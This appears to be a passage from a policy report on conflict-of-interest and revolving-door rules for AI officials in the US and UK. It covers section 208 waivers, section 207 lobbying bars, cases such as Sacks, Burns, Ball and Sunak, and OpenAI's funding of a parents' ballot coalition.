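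Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the technology leaders who reacted publicly to the Times article, and dozens of Sacks's friends in the industry defended him on X. Praise from executives who benefit from an official's policies is poor evidence that he is impartial. Yet Sacks had favored light regulation and fast AI development as an investor, and he might well have given Trump the same advice even if he had owned no shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgment than about his conflicts.

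### The day count

On September 17, 2025, five senators and three representatives asked Sacks how many days he had worked. In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on May 29 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every weekday. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit.

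That explanation is possible. A year has about 260 weekdays, so someone who works for the government on exactly half of them reaches 130, with no room for error. A call from California about chip exports could count as a day, and Sacks was also negotiating abroad and promoting legislation. The members of Congress asked for a list of his working days and the name of whoever was keeping count, but no public record shows whether he stayed within 130 days.

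Sacks stepped down on March 26, 2026, and said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Bose reported for Reuters. He then became co-chair of the president's science council, where he is leading its study of AI risk, so the 130-day limit ended one post but not his role in AI policy. The limit was also weak while he held the post, because nobody outside the White House could check how many days he had worked. A public log of days worked would take little effort to keep and would reveal little that an official's calendar does not.

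### Collin Burns and the AI testing center

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to Mitchell, the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

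The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and its account differs from the Post's on how far his appointment had gone.

Conflict-of-interest rules could have caused difficulties. Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, so he would have needed authorization to work on tests of its models during his first year away from the company. If he still owned Anthropic shares, section 208 would have kept him out of much more of the work. Even if a deputy can take over those decisions, a testing center has a problem when its director cannot discuss one of the leading developers.

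But officials with such a conflict usually sell the shares, stay out of some matters or get a waiver, and neither account mentions an attempt at any of these. The White House had made an exception before, when it gave Sacks a waiver that let him keep hundreds of AI-related investments. Burns's job at Anthropic was already known, but the company's relationship with the administration had changed. The administration had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

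The Burns case therefore looks more like a political exclusion than the application of a conflict-of-interest rule, though only the officials involved know for certain. Presidents have wide freedom to reject candidates for senior posts on political grounds, so the decision was probably lawful. It still sets a bad precedent for a testing body, because researchers at other companies might conclude that they are eligible for government jobs only if their employers stay on good terms with the White House.

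Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor. He had far fewer obvious ties to frontier developers than Burns. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had not said so when it announced his selection. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while the department looked for a successor. In about three months, the center had one choice for director withdrawn and another director resign, while it was working on testing standards for advanced AI.

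### Staff whose pay comes from outside

Some people work in government while an outside organization pays them. A company can lend the government an employee (a secondment), or a foundation can pay for a fellow to work in a government office. The government gets an expert it might not be able to afford, but the expert may feel answerable to both the government and the organization that pays her.

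The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. AI companies can instead lend staff to the Pentagon through an exchange program and keep paying them while they are there. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. Tech Force, a federal hiring program announced that December, lets partner companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia put forward employees for a period of government service.

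An employee on loan to the government is still subject to section 208, which treats her employer's interests as her own. The law does not treat the interests of her employer's funders the same way, which is the main issue in the dispute over Jason Matheny's hiring at the White House.

Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. He held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner obtained the hiring records for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.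 Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep such limits.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies to raise the concern that AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside".

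Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also sought comment from Matheny through RAND, the research organization he now runs, but printed none.

The documents support Buchanan on one important point. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Moskovitz's foundation did not pay for his White House work. The rest of the case against him depends on a long chain of connections from Buchanan to Georgetown, to its donor, and to a company the donor had invested in. Many people with no link to Anthropic supported the chip limits on national security grounds. The Examiner itself notes that donors often give money to people who already agree with them.

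The stronger criticism is that a donor who funds the training of AI policy experts can raise the number of officials who share his views without telling them what to do. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from the stake, but his charity can still benefit when Anthropic does.

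The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI fellows in agencies and congressional offices, has drawn similar complaints. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was a major funder and that the fellows might direct Congress toward long-term AI risks. Horizon denied promoting any such agenda. Section 208 doesn't cover congressional staff, so Congress has to rely on its own ethics rules. Congress could require each office that hosts a fellow to publish who pays the fellow and who the payer's main donors are. Members would then know as much about the fellows in their meetings as they can learn about lobbyists.

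### Matt Clifford in Britain

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that has backed hundreds of startups, including AI companies such as Tractable. He helped organize the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up the government's AI testing body. In January 2025 the government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan and accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations. He was still chair of Entrepreneur First when the government made him the prime minister's adviser on carrying out the plan that month.

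Clifford's plan recommended more public computing power, more government purchases from AI startups and looser copyright rules for training AI models. Any of these could help companies in his firm's portfolio. But many people in British technology wanted the same policies, and an adviser with no experience of startups would have known less about what startups needed. Clifford left the role in the summer of 2025 for family reasons.

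Britain has no direct equivalent of section 208 for government advisers. It relies on codes of conduct, declarations of interests and each department's judgment about what an adviser should stay out of. This makes it easy to recruit someone like Clifford quickly. It also means his department did not have to decide, under threat of criminal law, whether his holdings were too large for the work. The American process produced a questionable decision about Sacks, but it required the White House to give written reasons, which journalists could then compare with his investments.

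### Conflict rules for a new AI regulator

Section 208 covers the whole executive branch and all independent agencies, so it would apply to the staff of the AI agency that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September 2026, unless Congress exempted them. The former-employer rule would normally apply too. Under these default rules alone, the agency's officials could own shares in frontier developers as long as they stayed out of matters that affected those shares, and its leaders could get waivers.

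Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the staff of an AI licensing body in their 2023 framework. The rules were meant to prevent regulatory capture and limit the revolving door, but the senators left the details for later.

Older regulators offer models for those details. Federal law bars commissioners and staff of the Federal Communications Commission from having financial interests in many of the companies the commission regulates. The commission can exempt staff with minimal interests, but not commissioners. The Food and Drug Administration bars many employees from owning shares in companies it significantly regulates. These bans are easier to enforce than recusal, because an ethics officer needs to check only what an employee owns, not follow every meeting she attends.

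An AI agency would first have to decide which companies count as AI companies. Sacks's waiver shows how much depends on this definition, since 438 of his investments were outside the AI category. A ban on owning shares in any company that uses AI would cover most of the stock market. Congress could start with developers above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, then add their parent companies, large investors and main chip suppliers. Diversified funds should stay exempt, because many people hold them through their pensions and the agency would otherwise have trouble hiring.

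The case for banning share ownership is strongest for officials who can stop a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend work on a company's model, which could immediately raise the value of that company's competitors. An official with shares in a competitor would then profit from being strict, so owning shares could bias officials toward strictness as well as leniency.

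### Strict exclusion, expertise and pay

Some critics would go further and bar recent AI company employees from government AI jobs. Selling shares does not remove friendships, habits of thought or the hope of a better job later. A ban would also be simple to apply and would spare the government from judging each person's sincerity.

Excluding people who recently worked for AI developers would deprive a testing agency of much of the expertise it needs. Few people have trained or tested the largest models, and most of them learned how at a handful of companies. They may be the most likely to notice when a developer has chosen an easy test or left out an embarrassing result. A two-year exclusion would have kept out Burns, but not Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the government's testing institute in 2024. But the field changes every few months, so some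 of an expert's knowledge would be outdated after two years.

Lower pay makes the shortage worse. Most career federal jobs pay less than about $200,000 a year, and experienced AI researchers can earn several times that at a company. The engineer in the earlier example would also give up $900,000 of unvested shares. If the government demands these sacrifices and offers little in return, it will mostly attract people who are already rich, who strongly believe in the work, or who expect to earn the money back when they leave. The people who write conflict rules should worry most about the last group.

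Paying a small technical staff higher salaries would be better than granting more waivers. An extra $200,000 each for 50 testers would cost $10 million a year, not much more than the $7.5 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in one quarter. The testers would still earn less than the companies offer, but requiring them to sell their shares and give up outside salaries would be more reasonable.

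These cases support different rules for different jobs. A part-time specialist who explains how a test works can keep her company job if she has no say in the result. Someone who directs tests or sets national AI policy should sell her shares in the affected companies, even if the post is officially part-time, and stay out of decisions about her former employer for at least a year. A ban on hiring her would protect the agency from her old loyalties but leave it more dependent on what the companies choose to tell it.

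## Officials who leave government for AI companies

After an official leaves, the government can no longer make her sell shares or stay out of meetings, but it can limit what she does for her next employer. The main federal law on this, section 207 of the criminal code, restricts some of a former official's contacts with the government but does not forbid her to take a job at an AI company.

### The bars in section 207

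The strictest part of section 207 has no time limit. Under the U.S. Code, a former executive-branch official commits a crime when all of these are true:

1. She contacts or appears before a federal department, agency or court and intends to influence it.
2. She does so on behalf of someone other than herself or the United States.
3. The contact concerns a particular matter that the federal government is a party to, or that directly and substantially affects its interests.
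4. She worked on that matter personally and substantially while in government.
5. The matter involved specific parties when she worked on it.

The permanent bar covers junior and part-time staff as well as senior ones. In August 2024, for example, the government's AI testing institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. An official who negotiated OpenAI's agreement could never represent OpenAI, or anyone else, before the government on that agreement. If she had only helped to write a testing standard for all developers, the bar would not apply, because a general standard normally has no specific parties.

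The same section adds several shorter bars:

| Former official | Contacts the law forbids | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the executive branch | On specific-party matters pending under her responsibility in her last year | Two years |
| Senior official | With her old department or agency, on any matter | One year |
| Very senior official, such as a cabinet secretary | With her old department and top appointees elsewhere, on any matter | Two years |
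| Senator | With Congress, on any matter | Two years |
| Member of the House | With Congress, on any matter | One year |
| Well-paid congressional aide | With the whole Senate, or with the House office or committee where she worked | One year |

The bars that apply to "any matter" are the most important for AI regulation because they cover general rules. In the executive branch, they depend mainly on pay. An official normally counts as senior if her basic pay is at least 86.5% of the salary for level II of the Executive Schedule, a threshold of about $195,000 in 2025. A scientist at the testing center who earned $170,000 could therefore join a frontier developer and immediately ask her former colleagues for a weaker general standard. The one-year bar also doesn't cover a special government employee who served fewer than 60 days in her last year. It might not cover an adviser who takes no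 salary, as David Sacks did.

The Office of Government Ethics can treat a bureau as separate from the rest of its department, which lets many of the bureau's former senior staff lobby the rest of the department as soon as they leave. It cannot divide the Executive Office of the President this way, so a senior adviser who leaves the White House science office must wait a year before lobbying the national cyber director, even if the two never worked together.

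The bars apply to anyone who acts on another's behalf, paid or not, so a former official who makes a forbidden call for a company as a favor breaks the law. The one exception for unpaid work lets people under the one-year and two-year bars on "any matter" make statements based on their own special knowledge, provided they receive no compensation for them. That could help a retired official who explains a technical problem to her old agency, but probably not an OpenAI employee whose salary covers such conversations.

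### What former officials may still do

A former official can usually advise her new employer freely. She can explain which officials have doubts about a proposed rule, suggest arguments that might persuade them, and draft a letter for a colleague to sign. The rules restrict communications that officials can recognize as coming from her. Federal ethics regulations, reprinted by CustomsMobile, give the example of a consultant who writes a report for a client to submit to her former agency. She does not sign it, but it carries her firm's name and she expects the agency to know that she wrote it. Submitting the report would count as a communication from her.

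Section 207 restricts even private advice in a few situations. For a year, a former official who negotiated a treaty may not use certain confidential information to advise anyone about the continuing talks. This would cover an AI treaty that needed the Senate's consent. Also for a year, former senior officials may not help a foreign government influence US agencies, so a senior official who had negotiated chip exports to the United Arab Emirates could not immediately advise the Emirati government on getting more chips. Under one federal exchange program, companies lend employees to agencies. For a year after the loan ends, these employees may not help anyone seek or negotiate a contract with the agency that borrowed them.

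The executive-branch bars generally leave former officials free to lobby Congress. Taylor LaJoie handled relations with the Senate for the White House until February 2026, and by summer he was lobbying senators for a German utility (Shaw 2026, *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left*). Senators can lobby federal agencies as soon as they leave office. Laphonza Butler, who left the Senate in December 2024, became a consultant to OpenAI (Fang, *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*). She could not lobby Congress for OpenAI until December 2026, but she could advise the company on how Congress works.

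Another exception, particularly relevant to AI testing, lets a former executive-branch official give an agency purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts, even about a matter that the permanent bar covers. A government tester who moved to Anthropic could explain to her former colleagues why a model had behaved strangely, but she could not argue in the same conversation that they should drop the test.

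Section 207 does little to limit what she could tell Anthropic. Government testers may see unreleased models from Anthropic's rivals and learn where the models' safeguards fail. Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements can stop her from passing on those details, but she will still know which approaches failed elsewhere. Anthropic could benefit from that knowledge even if she never contacted an official.

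### No ethics pledge since January 2025

Presidents have often required political appointees to promise more than section 207 requires. President Biden's ethics pledge made appointees wait two years before lobbying their former agencies. It also included a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise people who lobby, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025).

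President Trump's first pledge, in 2017, was stricter as written. It lasted five years and covered background preparation and strategy as well as contacts with the old agency, according to K&L Gates lawyers writing in the National Law Review. Trump revoked it hours before leaving office in January 2021, so none of his appointees had to observe it for the full five years.

Shaw found that Trump had not replaced Biden's ethics pledge by July 2026, after revoking it. Akin Gump's *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees* explains that, without a new order, political appointees follow the same post-employment rules as other federal employees. Trump also promised during his campaign to stop former federal employees from taking jobs at companies they regulated. PolitiFact rated that promise "Stalled" in 2026.

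Shaw writes that recent moves from the administration to lobbying firms are legal because Trump rescinded the pledge. That is only part of the explanation, because section 207 still applies to some former officials, depending on details such as pay. Lobbying reports do not show which lobbyist contacted which office. Sean Cooksey, who was counsel to Vice President JD Vance until February, now works for the lobbying firm BGR, where his clients include the memory-chip maker SanDisk. BGR's report for SanDisk lists the White House among the offices it lobbied, but does not show whether Cooksey or a colleague made the contact.

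### Recent moves to OpenAI and Anthropic

Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House science office, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He helped write the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, and left government the next month. He was due to start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). His new team covers the company's internal governance and public policy, including "proposals for legislation" (quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*).

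Working on the plan would not normally trigger the permanent bar, because the plan set out general policies. If Ball's post counted as senior, the one-year bar would have overlapped with his OpenAI job for only a few weeks. Even during those weeks, he could have drafted bills and discussed them with Congress. In August he started a public blog for his team. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) says that the blog's posts give their authors' views, not OpenAI's. In any case, an essay for the public would not normally count as contact with an official.

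Ball also spent most of a year at a think tank between the two jobs, so his case is weaker evidence of an official favoring a future employer than a direct move would be. He told Axios that a frontier lab was a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it. OpenAI gains his knowledge of how the White House reasoned about AI, and a cooling-off period for lobbying would not prevent that.

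Thomas Lind joined OpenAI sooner after leaving government. In June 2026 he was head of policy for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and was planning to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). If Lind's post was senior, he is barred from lobbying the Executive Office of the President for OpenAI for a year after leaving. The ban would cover Cairncross, who helps lead the government's work on the White House accord, so Lind could not lobby him about the standards due in January 2027. Lind could still help OpenAI decide what to request, and a colleague could then make the request.

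Sihao Huang's move from government to Anthropic raises the same legal questions. The permanent bar would not apply if he worked only on general AI policy, but if he worked substantially on one company's export license, he could never represent anyone before the government on that license. Nobody has produced evidence that Ball, Lind or Huang broke these rules.

*OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's move to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and notes that critics have accused AI companies of hiring officials to influence regulation. Section 207 allows the move because sitting on a board is not a contact with the government. It also allows him to advise the board on how government testers think. The restriction would apply if he approached the government on OpenAI's behalf about a specific-party matter he had worked on, such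 as an agreement to test the company's models.

### More than 100 officials from the Biden administration

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) gives the largest count of such moves. By August the project had identified over 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. It argues that the companies want friends in a future Democratic administration and that Democrats should keep these former officials out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement.

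Some of the hires know a lot about how the government spends money on AI. Before joining OpenAI, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz worked in the Commerce Department office that subsidized chip factories. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from the National Security Council and Joel Meyer from the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up the department's first AI task force.

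For officials who stayed until Biden left office in January 2025, the one-year bar ended in January 2026, before the project published its count. The two-year bars will end in January 2027. The permanent bar still covers any grant, contract or investigation they worked on substantially. For example, someone who negotiated a chip subsidy for one manufacturer may never represent a company before the government on that award, but she may help OpenAI seek a different subsidy.

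The count shows that AI companies hire many former officials, but not how many of them try to influence policy. One former official, for example, manages a child safety project at Meta. The count's definition of the industry also includes defense contractors, consultants, trade groups and venture capital firms. Thousands of political appointees need new jobs whenever the White House changes parties, and the count does not compare AI with banking or medicine. It would be more useful if it separated people who deal with the government from people who build products or manage staff.

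These hires can also damage a company's access to government. Several former Biden staffers joined Anthropic in 2025, which annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reports that Anthropic also used Harrison Fields, a former Trump press aide, as a consultant. Fields said he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for it, but a consultant can still help a company understand an unfriendly White House without lobbying it.

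### Rishi Sunak and the British rules

Britain relies on advice instead of criminal law. Former ministers and senior officials must ask for advice before accepting most outside jobs within two years of leaving office. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, wanted to become a part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its advice on the roles in October 2025.

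Sunak had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and set up the government's team for examining frontier models, so he knew the subject and the officials. The committee advised him not to use privileged information from his time in office. It also advised him not to lobby the UK government for either company, or advise them on government bids and contracts, for two years after he left office as prime minister. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

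The British conditions restrict some private advice that US law would allow. An American official who had never worked on a particular contract could usually help her new employer prepare a bid for it, as long as she did not contact the agency. But Britain's two-year period runs from the day a minister leaves office, not from the day the new job starts. Sunak's lobbying ban therefore ended in July 2026, only about nine months after the committee published its advice. The condition on privileged information has no end date, and House of Commons rules separately restrict paid lobbying by sitting members such as Sunak.

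The committee could publish a letter saying that someone had broken the rules, but it could not punish them. In 2023 it criticized Boris Johnson, another former prime minister, for telling it about his new *Daily Mail* column only half an hour before the newspaper announced it, but he kept the column.

The government abolished the committee on October 13, 2025, days after the committee published its advice on Sunak. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles former senior civil servants and political advisers. The government also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules would have to repay their severance, a quarter of their annual ministerial salary. This is a weak deterrent, since a technology company could pay a former minister many times that amount.

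Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, became head of external affairs at Anthropic under a similar two-year lobbying ban. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* argues that his main value is his understanding of how officials make AI policy and what worries them, and that a temporary lobbying ban is probably not enough. The article's best-known example, Nick Clegg, would support this. He joined Facebook in 2018, three years after he stopped being deputy prime minister, so a two-year rule would not have affected him. Such a rule also would not affect George Osborne, who left government in 2016 and has joined OpenAI.

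### What connections are worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, separates the value of lobbyists' connections from the value of their expertise. It uses lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to track former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a connection but knows as much about the law as before. If clients pay only for expertise, the lobbyist's revenue should not change.

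Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office, or roughly $180,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was senior or sat on powerful committees. This is strong evidence that clients pay for access to particular politicians, but it does not show that clients got the laws they wanted. The lobbyists kept most of their revenue, so they were also selling knowledge or other connections.

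The result fits outside lobbyists better than people like Ball. Former Representative Cheri Bustos, for example, registered to lobby on AI for OpenAI through the firm Mercury, according to Fang. Clients probably hire such lobbyists partly for their relationships with members still in Congress. Anthropic was much less likely to gain useful access to the Trump administration by hiring former Biden staff in 2025, which suggests that it wanted their expertise or was preparing for a later administration.

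The study also found that a connection to a senator stayed valuable until the senator left office, which could take many years, so the connection may outlast a one-year cooling-off period. This is less of a problem in the executive branch, where many political appointees leave within a few years.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, examines whether officials favor future employers before leaving government. It uses records from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents and often move to law firms that represent applicants. Each examiner makes many similar decisions, and different examiners handle applications from the same firm. The researchers could check whether an examiner was more generous to a future employer than to other firms, and more generous than other examiners were to that same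 employer.

"From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture? Evidence from Patent Examiners" found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents also received fewer citations, a common but imperfect measure of quality, which makes it harder to argue that the examiners had simply recognized better applications.

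The closest comparison in AI to a patent examiner is a government scientist who tests models from a few companies that are also her most likely future employers. She may have a stronger reason to please them than an examiner does, because a frontier developer can offer several times her salary. But testers usually work in teams and cannot grant or refuse a legal right, as an examiner can. They also test too few models for anyone to measure small differences in leniency. A tester who wants a job might even be strict, to show a company how many faults she can find.

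A cooling-off period does nothing to discourage officials from doing favors before they leave unless it makes the future job less valuable. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* notes that federal law requires recusal during job negotiations, but the patent study suggests that this starts too late, because an examiner can favor a possible employer before negotiations begin. Having a second tester from outside the team review important results would help more, because the reviewer can question a lenient conclusion whatever the reason for it.

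### *Miller v. Ziegler*

Missouri voters adopted a stricter rule in 2018, amending the state constitution to bar legislators and legislative employees from working as paid lobbyists for two years after leaving. The Eighth Circuit ruled in 2024 that the ban violated the First Amendment as applied to three plaintiffs.

Three plaintiffs challenged the lobbying ban in *Miller v. Ziegler*. Rocky Miller was a former legislator and environmental engineer. Presidio Environmental wanted to hire him to seek a small change in a permitting law. John LaVanchy kept committee records for the legislature and wanted a better-paid job as a lobbyist. Judge David Stras (2024) applied strict scrutiny because the ban stopped the two men from lobbying altogether, whereas a disclosure law would have let them speak. The ban also stopped Presidio from choosing the advocate it thought would be most effective.

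Missouri said it wanted to prevent officials from trading favors for money. Stras accepted that aim but found no evidence that the ban served it. The state admitted during the case that it had none, and its expert mostly described former officials who had good access to their old colleagues. Her clearest case of corruption involved a speaker of the Missouri House who took bribes from a lobbyist while in office. The ban would not have prevented those bribes, because the speaker was not looking for a lobbying job and the lobbyist had never worked for the legislature.

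Stras also found the ban badly designed. It allowed occasional lobbying, which might carry the same risk, and did not apply to former executive-branch staff. Yet it stopped former legislative employees from lobbying state agencies and local governments, where a records specialist had no obvious influence. Stras noted that other states had bans of six months or a year, and suggested that a shorter ban might have been enough for Missouri.

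Stras's demand for evidence is reasonable, but corrupt job offers are hard to detect because a legislator can help a company and receive an offer a year later without either side mentioning a bargain. The economic studies would not fully meet his test. The lobbying study shows that access is valuable, which he said is not corruption. The patent study comes closer because it shows officials treating future employers better, but those officials were patent examiners, not legislators.

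The decision covers only the three plaintiffs and does not bind courts outside the Eighth Circuit. The Oregon Legislative Counsel's *Constitutionality of employment restrictions post-legislative service* (2025) concluded that Oregon's one-year ban probably remains valid. The ban stops former legislators, but not their staff, from accepting pay to lobby the legislature. Voters could suspect a bargain if a legislator voted on a bill and within months was earning money from its supporters. The counsel thought this appearance of corruption justified the ban, and noted that the federal appeals court covering Oregon requires less evidence than Stras did. It also thought a ban of up to two years would go too far, because it would limit access instead of corruption.

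The counsel admitted that its conclusion was "not entirely free from doubt". It is unclear why suspicion should justify a ban of 12 months but not 24, and a federal court in Ohio rejected a one-year ban in Thomas Brinkman's case. Still, Oregon's ban avoids several of the faults Stras found in Missouri's. The counsel warned against extending it to bodies over which legislators had no official power, because the argument about trading votes for jobs would not apply.

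The federal one-year bar on senior executive officials resembles Oregon's law in its length and its focus on the former workplace. Courts also tend to give the government more freedom to set conditions for its own employees than to regulate the public. The two-year bar on former senators looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge under Stras's reasoning. It covers only lobbying of Congress, but it lasts as long as Missouri's ban and also applies to unpaid lobbying.

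### How long a ban on AI officials should last

A five-year ban on lobbying their former agency would reduce the value of officials' connections more than a one-year ban would. By the time it ended, many of their former colleagues would have left and the rules would have changed. Even two years is a long time in AI policy. The ban would mainly burden lawyers and policy specialists, whose next job often involves dealing with the government.

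Researchers would lose much less, because most of them could work on models at OpenAI for years without lobbying anyone. A long ban on contacts would therefore do little to discourage them from government work, as long as they could still answer technical questions. A ban on employment, such as the one Trump promised in his campaign, would discourage them far more. If two years at the testing center disqualified a researcher from every frontier company, few people with the necessary skills would apply. Some of those who did would plan never to return to the industry, but others would be people no company wanted.

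Banning private advice would remove more of the advantage companies gain by hiring former officials. It would stop Lind, for instance, from preparing the arguments that a colleague takes to Cairncross. But investigators could rarely prove who suggested an argument in a private meeting, and a broad ban would keep former officials out of many ordinary policy jobs. A narrower ban could cover only advice on lobbying the official's old office, for one year.

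The best starting point is to apply the existing one-year bar to everyone who designs tests or drafts rules for frontier AI, whatever they earn. A scientist paid $170,000 can now lobby her former colleagues as soon as she leaves government. Under this change she would have to wait a year to lobby them, but she could still take the job. Congress could add the restriction on advice for officials who directed policy, and require companies to publish the names and former posts of the people it covers. A longer ban would need evidence that one year is too short, to justify the loss of recruits and to survive review by a court that reasons as Stras did.

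## Advocacy through coalitions, funded nonprofits and political committees

A cooling-off period applies to an individual, and lobbying registration depends on what a company's own employees do. A company can get around both by paying an organization that employs other people. If Congress made the safety researcher in the earlier example register before she briefed senators, her employer could fund a parents' coalition and let its director give the briefing. The senators might trust the director more, because a parents' group seems to have no commercial interest.

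### What each intermediary must disclose

Coalitions, nonprofits and trade associations register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act if their lobbying meets the Act's tests. Super PACs and employee-funded committees report to the Federal Election Commission instead.

| Intermediary | Funders it must normally name under federal law | What outsiders may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Organizations that give over $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and help direct it | Who pays for its ads, research and organizing |
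| Advocacy nonprofit | The same, if it lobbies | Most of its other donors |
| Trade association | The same, if it lobbies | What each member pays and asks for |
| Super PAC | Anyone who gives more than $200 a year | Who funds a nonprofit that donates to it |
| Employee-funded committee | Anyone who gives more than $200 a year | Whether a manager encouraged the gift |

A super PAC can accept unlimited sums from people and companies, but it cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its ads with them. An employee-funded committee, which usually carries the company's name, can give to candidates. The company can pay the committee's running costs, but donations must come from individuals, who can each give up to $5,000 a year. An executive who wants to spend millions on an election will therefore choose a super PAC.

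### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and AI that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the two sides then prepared rival ballot measures. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had combined these into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to identify young users, stop targeting ads at children and undergo yearly independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership greatly appealed to the company.

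The San Francisco Standard later investigated the campaign behind the measure. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee the day before the announcement, according to a summary of the newspaper's findings by Mysterium VPN, a software company. The committee went public on March 17 as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million.

In February, child-safety groups received emails that described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that neither the emails nor the coalition's public materials disclosed that OpenAI was the main funder. Organizers at several nonprofits told the Standard that they were blindsided, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader who described "a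 very grimy feeling". At least two groups withdrew, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

In OpenAI's defense, it had announced its support for the ballot measure in January. NBC Bay Area also reported that the company was "joining forces" with the coalition, in a story reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But that phrase suggests that OpenAI had joined an existing parents' group, when its own lawyers had set the group up. A nonprofit could know that OpenAI supported the bill without knowing that it was paying for the whole campaign.

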